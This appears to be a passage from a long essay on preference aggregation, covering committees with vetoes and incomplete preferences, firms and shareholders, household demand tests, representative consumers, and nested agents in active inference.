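The *order dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings whose points of agreement make up that order. A complete ranking has dimension one. The preferences that members 1 and 2 share have dimension two. A partial order that ranks no option above another also has dimension two, however many options there are, because any ranking and its reverse agree on nothing. Members 2 and 3 have opposite rankings, so nobody could tell from the committee's choices that member 1 belongs to it.

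Hiraguchi proved that the dimension is at most n/2 when there are n options and n is at least four. Some partial orders reach this limit. For example, suppose there are six options in three pairs, A and a, B and b, C and c, and the committee prefers each capital letter to the small letters of the other two pairs but compares nothing else. Since it can't compare A with a, some member must rank a above A. The same is true of the other two pairs. But no member can rank both a above A and b above B, because every member ranks A above b and B above a, so the ranking would contain a cycle. The committee therefore needs at least three members.

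### Lotteries

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, extended this approach to choices between lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, later proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except completeness, provided the number of prizes is finite. A person with such preferences likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The theorem also covers many infinite sets of prizes.

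We combine two such agents by pooling their sets of utility functions, an operation that is again closed and associative. If Alice and Bob each have one utility function, any positively weighted sum of the two respects every preference they share. So each merged agent that Harsanyi's method could produce fills the gaps in their joint preferences in one possible way.

Lotteries can also reveal agreement that rankings don't show. Suppose member 1 gives X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, and member 2 gives them 0.5, 0 and 1. They disagree about whether Y is better than Z. But a coin toss between X and Z has an expected utility of 0.5 for member 1 and 0.75 for member 2, so both prefer it to Y.

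*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) interprets the utility functions as a person's "rational selves", each with a veto. It then drops transitivity and continuity as well as completeness, but keeps the independence axiom. Under these weaker assumptions, the person likes p at least as much as q when each of a given set of coalitions contains at least one self that does. Majority voting among three people has this form, with the three possible pairs as the coalitions. A definition of an agent that drops all three conditions therefore includes groups with cyclic preferences.

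### Can anyone exploit the committee?

A trader can easily exploit an agent with cyclic preferences by charging it a small fee for each swap in a series that ends with the agent holding what it started with. Such arguments are a standard reason to think that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise a utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered the committee with vetoes as a counterexample. Every member has to approve each swap, so nobody can exploit the committee in this way, but it has no utility function.

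The order of the offers can affect which option the committee ends up with. Suppose members 1 and 2 start with a fourth option, W, which both rank last. They accept whichever of X and Z they are offered first and then refuse the other, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome, as in the conference vote.

Wentworth's main example of this *path dependence* is a financial market. Which traders grow rich may depend on the route the market takes, so the market can end up with different portfolios even at the same prices. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. Economists say that such a market has no *representative agent*.

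He also imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other and has no preference between them. The preferences then form a partial order, so a committee can represent them.

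Wentworth suggested that human behaviour resembles the choices of a committee in which every member has a veto. One reader found it more plausible that the parts of a mind decide by majority than unanimously. Another replied that perhaps only a few parts are strong enough to block any particular decision, and that these look like a committee with vetoes. The Dushnik–Miller theorem can't settle the question, because it shows that such a committee can represent any partial order, including the preferences of an undivided person who finds some choices hard.

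### A deal to give up vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and people sometimes offer them a different one. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Each gives his favourite a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. If pepperoni is X, mushroom is Y and anchovy is Z, John and David are members 1 and 2 of our committee.

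John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both dropped these vetoes, the two swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom. Their joint ranking would then be complete, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

This deal may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose John and David expect to be offered anchovy in place of mushroom on 20 evenings, and pepperoni in place of anchovy on 60. If both give up their vetoes, David is worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for John and David to hold a lottery when they sign the contract. In this case, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability one-third.

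| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 180 |
| With the lottery (average) | 0 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 220 |

They still expect 60 evenings of anchovy, but 20 evenings of mushroom have become 20 evenings of pepperoni, so both gain. If David loses the lottery, their ranking is complete. If he keeps his veto, the committee still can't compare pepperoni with anchovy, but it now prefers both to mushroom. A utility function can represent this by giving pepperoni and anchovy the same value.

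Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal like this is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If they are right, a committee with vetoes is unstable, because its members have a reason to turn it into a utility maximiser. They challenge economists with the argument that if a market has no representative agent, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

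Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. One is that John and David consider only one swap at a time when they trade, but look far ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the foresight could come from a designer or from evolution. John and David must also have the same beliefs about future offers, although bets might help if they don't. Bargaining can also break down, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed: private information can prevent a buyer and a seller from completing trades that would benefit both.

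### Looking ahead instead

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley blamed the problem on the rule for using vetoes, not on incomplete preferences. He has a stake in this dispute because he proposed in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that AI systems be trained with incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. It forbids a sequence if another available one has an outcome that is at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

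Suppose an agent with John and David's joint preferences has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap that for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule forbids the agent to keep the mushroom pizza, because it could end up with pepperoni. Yet when only mushroom and anchovy are available, the agent still has no preference between them.

Wentworth objected that an agent usually doesn't know which trades will come later. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 40 per cent chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, swapping mushroom for anchovy gives John an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom. David still gains, so the agent can't compare the two choices, and the rule allows either.

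Another commenter thought that keeping the mushroom pizza was still a mistake. If the offer of pepperoni comes, the agent will wish it had swapped, and if the offer doesn't come, it will have nothing to regret either way, since it can't compare mushroom with anchovy. Thornley answered that "can't compare" doesn't mean "equally good". An agent that always followed this reasoning could end up with cyclic preferences, and it would let a small chance of an extra dollar decide between careers as an accountant and a musician.

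Petersen (2023) supports Thornley in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them earlier. He proves that an agent who applies this rule by reasoning backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

The remaining worry is that an agent's past choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, which Petersen calls "trammelling". He likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will choose, but it could equally have set off towards the water. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps may close, but he proves that others always remain. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the proposal "just frontloads all the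 trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it picks a plan.

Petersen's theorems seem to refute the claim that a single agent with incomplete preferences must follow a plan that is worse by its own standards. They are less useful to a committee. Once John and David have swapped mushroom for anchovy, David has his favourite of the three and good reason to veto pepperoni. The Caprice Rule allows them to stop there, although John is worse off than at the start. John will therefore want a binding promise from David not to veto pepperoni before he agrees to the first swap. Such a promise can cover a single plan and needn't complete the committee's preferences, but the members need some way to enforce it.

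### What each new member costs

Without such deals, a new member can remove comparisons from the committee's preferences but can never add one. Ten members who ranked options at random would agree about a given pair only once in 512 times. Real members often have similar tastes, but unanimity is still hard to reach. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring X to Y, ten members will all prefer X about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty members about 0.5 per cent.

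Once a committee has no comparisons left between options, merging it with other agents cannot restore any. The result is still a partial order, so closure holds. But we can predict only that such a committee will keep whatever it has, and that prediction doesn't require attributing beliefs or goals to it, just as it wouldn't for a stone.

Markets avoid this paralysis because traders can compensate each other. Wentworth notes that they can respond to an outside offer by trading among themselves until nobody objects. A committee could do the same by paying its objectors, if its members have something to pay with and value it enough. Each option would then have to specify who pays whom as well as which pizza to order. Large groups that act only by unanimous consent probably need either payments like these or members who already want much the same things.

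## Firms and households: contracts or single decision-makers

A company's owners can pay each other to settle disputes, and those who dislike its plans can sell their shares. Textbook writers usually ignore disagreements among the owners and treat the company as one agent that maximises profit. Economists have long argued over whether this assumption can be derived from facts about the owners or is only a convenience.

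### The firm as a meeting point of contracts

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, thought that economists had no theory of the firm, only a theory of markets that treated the firm as a "black box" choosing the most profitable inputs and outputs. In their view, nobody had explained how people with conflicting aims inside the firm produced that result.

Jensen and Meckling proposed that a firm is a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals, including employees, suppliers, customers, lenders and shareholders. They applied the same idea to universities, hospitals, private clubs, cities and the US federal government. A corporation differs from these because people can own shares in whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, and can usually sell those shares without anyone's permission. They saw little sense in asking what is "inside" a firm and what is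 "outside" it, since an employee and a customer both simply have contracts with it.

On this view, anyone who asks what a firm's goal should be is mistaking the firm for a person. A firm's behaviour, like the wheat market's, is the outcome of many people pursuing their own ends, and we don't attribute motives to the wheat market. Agents combine into a set of contracts rather than another agent, which is the failure Kulveit complained of.

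Jensen and Meckling kept the assumption that each individual maximises something, and used it to explain why firms often don't. Suppose a founder who runs her own company is considering a lavish office that costs £100,000 and is worth £60,000 to her. As sole owner, she won't buy it. If she sells half her shares, she bears only £50,000 of the cost, so she buys it. Neither her tastes nor the company's opportunities have changed, but the company now does something that lowers its total value.

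People who buy her shares can foresee this and will pay less for them, so she has a reason to accept an auditor or a spending limit. Jensen and Meckling defined *agency costs* as the sum of what owners spend on watching a manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains. A firm that does not maximize profit may still be the best arrangement its members can manage.

The comparison with the wheat market is less convincing. A person's behaviour is also the outcome of a complicated process, yet we still describe it in terms of goals. Unlike the wheat market, many companies pass Dennett's test.

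### When all the owners agree

In one situation, the textbook picture follows from the owners' own wishes. Suppose a firm has two owners, one patient and one impatient, and is considering a project that costs each of them 100 now and returns each of them 121 next year. The patient owner would give up 100 now for anything over 105 next year, while the impatient owner wants at least 130. If neither can borrow or lend, the patient owner approves the project and the impatient owner refuses.

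Now suppose both can borrow and lend at 10 per cent. The impatient owner borrows 110, puts 100 into the project and spends the other 10 straight away. Next year the project's 121 exactly repays the loan, so the owner has gained 10 at no later cost. The patient owner puts in 100 and gets 121 next year, instead of the 110 the bank would have paid. Both approve the project, as would anyone who prefers more money to less. Its *present value*, 121 ÷ 1.1 = 110, exceeds its cost of 100, and we can calculate this without knowing anything about the owners.

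The separation theorem goes back to the economist Irving Fisher. According to HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, it holds that the best investment depends on neither the owner's preferences nor how the firm raises the money. Jack Hirshleifer's 1970 textbook, quoted by Econlib, gives the conditions as perfect competition and complete markets.

Markets are complete when people can trade in everything they care about, including what happens in uncertain events. Kenneth Arrow suggested how to model this, and Gérard Debreu developed the idea. A good is defined partly by the event in which it is delivered, as Jacques Drèze explained in *Investment under private ownership* (1974, reprinted 1987). An umbrella delivered if it rains and an umbrella delivered if it stays dry are then different goods, with different prices.

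With such markets, even owners who disagree about the facts can agree about what their firm should do. Suppose Alice and Bob own a firm together. As before, she thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 per cent and he thinks it is 10 per cent. The firm can make umbrellas, which bring in 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, or ice cream, which brings in 12 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. If each decided alone, Alice would choose umbrellas and Bob would choose ice cream.

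Suppose, however, that anyone can buy or sell tickets on the weather. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.4, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry costs 0.6. The ice cream is then worth 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 today and the umbrellas only 10 × 0.4 = 4. Alice should vote for ice cream too. For every 10 she would have received from umbrellas in the rain, she can get 18 by selling her claim on the ice cream for 7.2 and buying 18 rain tickets.

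When Alice and Bob tried to merge into an expected-utility maximiser, they had to agree on one probability of rain and a weight for each of them. The firm needs neither, because it uses market prices instead. But it is a much simpler agent than its owners. It has no beliefs of its own about the weather, and its ranking of umbrellas and ice cream changes whenever the prices do.

The value of a group of textbook firms is the sum of their values, so a holding company maximises the total by having each subsidiary maximise its own value, provided that no subsidiary affects another's profits. The same is true with any number of layers of holding companies. The textbook firm therefore has closure and associativity, but only because complete markets have already made the owners' differences irrelevant.

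### When prices no longer settle the matter

Real markets are incomplete. A bank that pays savers 10 per cent might charge borrowers 25 per cent, and as Puu and Ruiz (2008) point out, the separation argument then fails. The impatient owner can borrow only about 97 against next year's 121, less than the project costs, while the patient owner still wants to go ahead.

Uncertainty causes a more general problem. If nobody sells tickets that pay out depending on the weather, a pound that arrives only if it rains has no market price. Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, conclude that one can then no longer add up a firm's profits at different dates and in different events, so "maximise profit" isn't a well-defined instruction. If we ignore dislike of risk, the umbrellas are worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob, while the ice cream is worth 1.2 to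 her and 10.8 to him.

Drèze looked for a replacement that relies on payments between shareholders, as did Hart and Grossman. In Hart and Grossman's version, the firm maximises the sum of the owners' private valuations, weighted by their initial shareholdings. If Alice owns 60 per cent and Bob 40 per cent, umbrellas score 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 and ice cream scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 10.8 = 5.04, so the firm makes umbrellas. Given their shares, Alice gains 4.68 from this choice and Bob loses 3.92. She can pay him 4 to accept it, which leaves both better off than if the firm made ice cream.

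The result resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum, but here the weights are shareholdings, and the valuations are comparable because they are in money. The firm again has a single objective, but that objective depends on how the shares are divided. If Alice and Bob swap their holdings, umbrellas score 4.2 and ice cream 6.96, so the firm switches to ice cream even though neither of them has changed their mind.

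Because shares change hands, a theory has to specify whose valuations count. Drèze chose those who hold shares after trading, while Hart and Grossman chose those who held them before. Hart and Grossman also had to assume that shareholders all have what they call "competitive perceptions" of how a new plan would affect share prices. Drèze, Lachiri and Minelli (2009), in *Stock prices, anticipations and investment in general equilibrium*, extend the approach to many dates and have each shareholder tell the firm how much a little more profit would be worth to them. Alice would then have a reason to exaggerate how much she values umbrellas, as she had when merging with Bob.

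In practice, shareholders mostly vote and don't compensate those who lose. DeMarzo (1993), in *Majority Voting and Corporate Control*, studied firms in incomplete markets where each share carries a vote. He found that, barring coincidences, any production plan that can survive every majority vote is the one that suits the largest shareholder best.

A rough argument shows why. Suppose a plan has many adjustable features, and no small change to it would win the votes of more than half the shares. If every shareholder wanted some change, then for nearly any small change, each shareholder would support either that change or its reverse. Since neither can win a majority, the supporters of each would have to hold exactly half the shares. That would be a coincidence, so some shareholder must be content with the plan as it is.

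If this person owns a fraction s of the shares, support for any proposal must lie between ½ − s and ½, because neither the proposal nor its reverse can win. If the proposal changes gradually until one other shareholder switches sides, support changes by that shareholder's holding. Support must stay within a range of width s, so nobody else can own more than s.

This is close to Arrow's dictator, except that the dictator may own only 5 per cent of the company. There may also be no stable plan. DeMarzo also considered a board of directors that controls which proposals come to a vote, and found that shareholders outside the board then have no influence on what the firm produces.

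A firm's owners can disagree even when markets are complete, if the firm is large enough to affect prices. A General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want GM to charge less than the most profitable price, and one who works in its factories may want higher wages. Someone who holds shares in GM and its competitors may want the companies to compete less fiercely.

### Owners who care about more than money

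Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that shareholders can also disagree over ethical concerns. Many people pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken, so they would probably also want a company they own to consider pollution or the treatment of animals.

In Hart and Zingales's main example, a company can make a profit of 150 and cause pollution that costs other people 60, or make 100 and cause none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for their own money). A shareholder who feels responsible for the decision compares 100 with 150 − 60λ, and votes for the clean option if λ is greater than 5/6. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible for the damage only in proportion to their shares, because otherwise it would outweigh everything else for small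 shareholders.

If the owners vote, the one with the median λ decides. The company then behaves just like a person whose concern about pollution equals the median, so in this model the group is the same kind of agent as its members. Majority voting works here, as it did for the three bears and their porridge, because a single number captures all the differences between voters. If shareholders also disagree about wages and animal welfare, there may be no median shareholder, and majority voting can again produce cycles.

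A takeover can give the opposite result with the same owners. Suppose everyone expects the company to stay clean, which makes it worth 100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 110, and announces a plan to force out the remaining shareholders at 105 after winning control. Each small shareholder knows their own decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it. If the bid fails, they can buy back at 100 what they sold at 110. If it succeeds, they get 110 instead of 105. They all sell, and the bidder can then pollute and make 150, even if most of them would have voted against polluting.

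Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer would have to pay 150 for a company that will earn 100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift". They think it is weaker in the United States than it used to be, because court decisions now restrict such two-price offers and takeover defences often force a bidder to win a vote first.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it. To support this assumption, Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10 to 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. This is evidence that people avoid situations where they would feel obliged to be generous, but not answering the door is quite different from selling shares.

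Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and let their owners do good with it. This works if the owners can undo the damage cheaply. If cleaning up the pollution costs them 40, they should take the 150, pay for the cleaning and keep 110. But Hart and Zingales argue that making money and doing good often can't be separated. Owners worried about mass shootings would probably achieve more if Walmart stopped selling high-capacity magazines than if they spent its profits from those sales on campaigns for gun control. Hart and Zingales add in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders increasingly press companies on environmental and social questions, sometimes at the expense of market value, which is hard to understand if owners want only the highest share price.

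### Persons by decree

A company is a person in law, however these disputes are resolved. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and own shares in other companies, which can own shares in others. Closure therefore holds because it is stipulated in law. Whatever the members are like and however badly they get on, registering a company creates a legal person that can join with others to form another one.

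Jensen and Meckling called the firm a legal fiction, meaning that the law allows certain organisations to be treated as individuals. But they also described the contracts as holding between this fiction and the people who supply labour, materials and capital. Only a legal person can be party to a contract, so their theory needs something very like an individual at the centre of these contracts. Having a company in the middle also greatly reduces the number of contracts. If 1,000 shareholders each had to sign with each of 1,000 suppliers, they would need a million contracts, but 2,000 are enough if everyone signs with the company instead.

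The decree gives a company legal rights and duties but no consistent goals. If two people each own half of a company and agree on nothing, the company still owes taxes but can't make a decision. A shell company with no staff may be only a name on a bank account. Conversely, a criminal gang can pursue a plan for years without legal existence. A lawyer's test for personhood and Dennett's test for agency therefore often give different results.

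The law does not make aggregation associative either. A family with 51 per cent of a holding company controls it. If the holding company owns 51 per cent of a manufacturer, the family controls that too, although its share of the manufacturer's profits is only about 26 per cent. Adding another 51 per cent holding company between them would reduce that share to about 13 per cent without ending the family's control. If all the shareholders held their shares in the manufacturer directly, the family's 26 per cent would not be a majority. The result depends on the grouping, as it did when four supporters out of nine carried the vote on moving office.

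Companies can also hold shares in each other. If each of two companies owns 30 per cent of the other, each is a member of its own member. None of the aggregation rules in the earlier cases allows for this, because they all build a group from members that already exist.

### Do couples buy like one person?

Households give economists a better chance to test the single-agent picture, because governments record what families buy and economists can compare this with what people who live alone buy. Economists have usually treated a household as one consumer with one utility function. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note that this is hard to reconcile with the principle that economic theory should start from individuals. Buchanan made the same complaint about Arrow. The single-consumer model might still describe the data, however.

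In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used a series of Canadian surveys of household spending to test whether a couple behaves as one agent. They applied the same test to single people as a check on the method. If single people also failed, the fault might lie with the theory of demand or the statistics rather than with treating a couple as one agent.

The test concerns how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and a consumer receives just enough extra money to be as well off as before. If they then buy two more coffees a month, a penny rise in the price of coffee, compensated in the same way, must lead them to buy two more teas a month. Economists call this *Slutsky symmetry*. It follows from how prices affect the smallest budget that keeps the consumer equally well off. A penny rise in the price of tea raises this budget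 by a penny for each tea they buy, so demand for tea is the rate at which the budget rises with the price of tea. The same is true of coffee, so the effect of coffee's price on demand for tea and the effect of tea's price on demand for coffee are the same second derivative of the budget, taken in a different order.

A couple need not obey this rule even if they never waste a penny. Browning and Chiappori assumed only that the couple's choices are efficient, so that neither partner could be better off without the other being worse off. We can then describe the couple as maximising

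μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the partners' utilities and μ is the first partner's weight. This is Harsanyi's formula with one difference: the weight may change with prices and incomes. If the price of childcare rises, for example, one partner may find it harder to keep a job and so lose influence at home.

The effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i, after compensation, is then

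Sᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ.

T is the response with the weight held fixed, and it is symmetric because a couple with a fixed weight acts like one person. The number bⱼ is how much a change in the price of good j shifts the weight, and aᵢ is how much a shift in the weight changes purchases of good i. Since all departures from symmetry come through this one weight, they must form a matrix of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Testing for this pattern requires data on at least five goods, because with fewer, almost any departure would fit.

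The single people passed the symmetry test, but the couples failed both it and a test of *income pooling*, which requires that a household's purchases depend only on its total income and not on who earned it. Browning and Chiappori could not, however, reject any of the restrictions that follow from efficiency, so the Canadian couples' purchases were consistent with a working agreement between two people but not with a single decision-maker.

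Passing such a test isn't proof, because a real departure may be too small for the survey to detect. But the evidence on income comes from several studies. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found that how much childless Canadian couples spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's wealth. In 1993, Bourguignon, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene reported that French households also failed the test for a single decision-maker but passed the one for efficiency.

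A policy change in Britain came closer to an experiment. In the late 1970s the government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If each household had a single utility function, its spending should have depended little on which parent received the money.

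Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) later made the efficiency test easier to apply by showing, in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, how to do without differences in prices. They used *distribution factors*, which affect the partners' bargaining power but not their tastes or total budget. These might include the wife's share of income and divorce laws. If both factors affect purchases only through the weight μ, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every purchase. Suppose a rise in the wife's share of income adds £2 to spending on her clothes and takes £1 from restaurant meals. A change in divorce law that adds £4 to spending on her clothes must then take £2 from restaurant meals.

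Some households are neither one agent nor a pair with an efficient contract. In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often farm separate plots, and Christopher Udry found in the mid-1990s that women's plots received significantly less labour and fertiliser than comparable plots farmed by men in the same household. Moving some labour and fertiliser from his plots to hers would have raised the household's total harvest, and the couple could have shared the gain. One possible reason they didn't is that neither could rely on a promise about who would get the extra crop, the problem Ngo raised about mergers.

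Treating a family as one consumer also hides which of its members go without. Using body measurements from the Philippines, Haddad and Kanbur (1990) estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the inequality between individuals was within households.

### A market as one consumer

Economists who model whole countries often replace millions of buyers with a *representative consumer*, who has the buyers' combined income and makes purchases equal to their total. This is similar to mistaking a market for a person, which Jensen and Meckling thought nobody would do.

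Such a consumer usually doesn't exist, for the same reason that couples fail the test of income pooling. Suppose Alice spends 80p of every extra pound on bread and Bob spends 20p. If £10 moves from Alice to Bob, the pair spend £6 less on bread, although their total income and prices haven't changed. No single consumer with that income would match the pair's spending both before and after the transfer.

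In 1953 Terence Gorman worked out when the distribution of income makes no difference. Everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way, whatever their income. In the formulation he gave later, the highest utility that person i can reach with income mᵢ at prices p must take the form

aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ,

where a may differ from person to person but b may not. Alice may therefore need more bread than Bob to begin with, but after that their spending must rise in step. Adding up everyone's utilities gives the sum of the a terms plus b times total income, which has the same form. Consumers of this kind combine into another consumer of the same kind, in any order and without weights. The price is that the rich and the poor must use an extra pound identically, and surveys of spending on food have contradicted that since the nineteenth century.

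Fixing the distribution of income can achieve the same thing under other assumptions. If Alice always spends 80 per cent of her income on bread, Bob always spends 20 per cent of his, and Alice always receives 60 per cent of their joint income, the pair will spend 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 per cent of it on bread. One consumer who spends 56 per cent of income on bread can then represent them, but only while their shares of the joint income stay the same.

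A representative consumer can also be a poor guide to what people want. In 1992, Alan Kirman drew attention to cases in which the representative consumer's purchases match everybody's total purchases, but it prefers one of two policies when every real consumer prefers the other. Its preferences then violate the Pareto condition.

Without special assumptions, a market retains very little of its members' rationality. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they have to sell. If each consumer maximises an ordinary utility function, the market's excess demand is continuous, it stays the same when every price doubles, and the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell. They proved that nothing else follows from the consumers' rationality.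 Any pattern with these three properties can come from some set of rational consumers, as long as no price is close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods.

A market may demand more of something as its price rises, or have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand. A couple's demand is easier to test because only the relative weight given to the two people can shift. Each additional member allows one more independent departure from symmetry, and with enough members any pattern of demand passes the test.

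The theorem doesn't imply that real markets behave so strangely, because its proof relies on being able to choose consumers with whatever tastes and possessions produce the desired pattern. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if one can observe what each person owns as well as the market prices, the assumption that everyone maximises utility rules out some observations. But to apply their test, an economist needs information about individuals that a model with one representative consumer leaves out.

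## Nested systems in active inference

Economists define a consumer the same way for a household as for a person, which let Browning and Chiappori ask whether a couple behaves like one consumer. Supporters of active inference, a theory that grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience, apply a single definition of an agent more widely, to cells, brains, people and societies. They also propose conditions under which several such agents make up another agent.

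### Goals as predictions

An agent in active inference has a *generative model*, a probability distribution over both its observations and the hidden states of the world that cause them. The agent tries to keep its model and observations consistent, either by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

Suppose Ana is in her study. In her model, there is a one in five chance that the window is open, and she will feel cold 90 per cent of the time if it is open and 10 per cent of the time if it is shut. The model's probability that she feels cold is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The *surprise* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, so when Ana feels cold tonight, the surprise is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35.

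Surprise is hard to calculate in realistic models, so the theory uses a quantity called *variational free energy*:

free energy = surprise + gap.

The gap measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those given by Bayes' rule, and it is never negative. If Ana still thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the window is open, the gap is 0.52 and her free energy is 1.87. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 per cent. Adopting that belief reduces the gap to zero and her free energy to 1.35. Changing her belief further can't lower her free energy, but she can shut the window. Her model gives feeling warm a probability of 74 per cent, so once she is warm again her surprise is 0.30.

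On this account, Ana's wish to be warm is her expectation that she usually will be. But a hungry person could then avoid surprise by learning to expect hunger. Modellers prevent this by holding some expectations fixed. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) calls these the *preference prior*. Since the agent can't revise them, it can only act to make them come true.

To choose between plans, an agent has to estimate free energy for observations it hasn't made yet. One part of this estimate measures how far the plan's likely results are from the preferred ones, and another measures how uninformative the resulting observations would be. A robot footballer that can't see the ball may therefore move to get a better view before it heads for goal.

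Alice and Bob had trouble merging both their probabilities and their utilities. Active inference represents goals and beliefs with the same type of object. Some theorists simplify this further and represent an agent using only a probability distribution over outcomes.

### Where an agent ends

The theory also separates an agent from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*, a set of states between the inside of a system and the outside. Anyone who knows the blanket states learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

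A submarine gives a rough illustration. Its *external states* are the sea and other ships, and its *internal states* include the crew's charts and plans. Its *sensory states*, such as sonar readings, depend on the sea and influence the crew, who can't change them directly. Its *active states*, such as the angle of the rudder, depend on the crew and influence the sea, which can't change them directly. The sensory and active states together form the blanket.

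The *free-energy principle* connects blankets with inference. De Vries (2026) sets out its assumptions for engineers in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. The principle assumes that the system and its environment change by a steady drift plus random noise, that they have a steady state, meaning the probability of finding them in any given condition stays the same over time, and that the system has a Markov blanket. Under these assumptions, the internal and active states tend to move towards values that are more probable in the steady state, given what the system senses. Since improbable states are surprising, the system behaves as if it were avoiding surprise.

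Beliefs enter only when we interpret the internal states as representing a probability distribution over the external ones. De Vries points out that the dynamics don't require this interpretation and that several such interpretations are possible. Supporters are often careful about this too. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, write that living things behave "as if" they encoded beliefs, and that the hidden causes in an organism's model may be "explanatory fictions".

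### How two agents become one

Suppose two robots play football on the same team, as in a smaller version of de Vries's example. Each robot has internal states, such as its beliefs about where the ball is going. We can sort its other states by whether they interact with the teammate or with the rest of the pitch.

| | Facing the pitch | Facing the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory states | Camera view of the ball and opponents | Sight of the teammate's position and gestures |
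| Active states | Running and kicking | Signals, such as a call for the ball |
| External states | Ball, opponents and touchlines | Passing lanes and the robots' relative positions |

When robot 1 intends to pass, this intention produces a signal that travels through robot 1's active states into the space between the robots. Robot 2 detects the signal through its sensory states and gets ready to receive the ball.

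To treat the pair as one agent, we redraw the boundary around both robots. The states in the middle column keep their roles. The two camera views are the pair's sensory states, running and kicking are its active states, and the ball and opponents are external to it. Everything in the right-hand column becomes internal to the pair, along with both robots' beliefs. A call for the ball is an action for robot 1 and an observation for robot 2, but it is internal to the pair, like a signal between two brain cells.

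De Vries lists three conditions for this to work.

1. The members influence each other only through their blankets, never by a direct link between their internal states.
2. Each member's own inference runs faster than the influence between members, so we can replace the rapid fluctuations inside each one with averages.
3. The group as a whole has a steady state.

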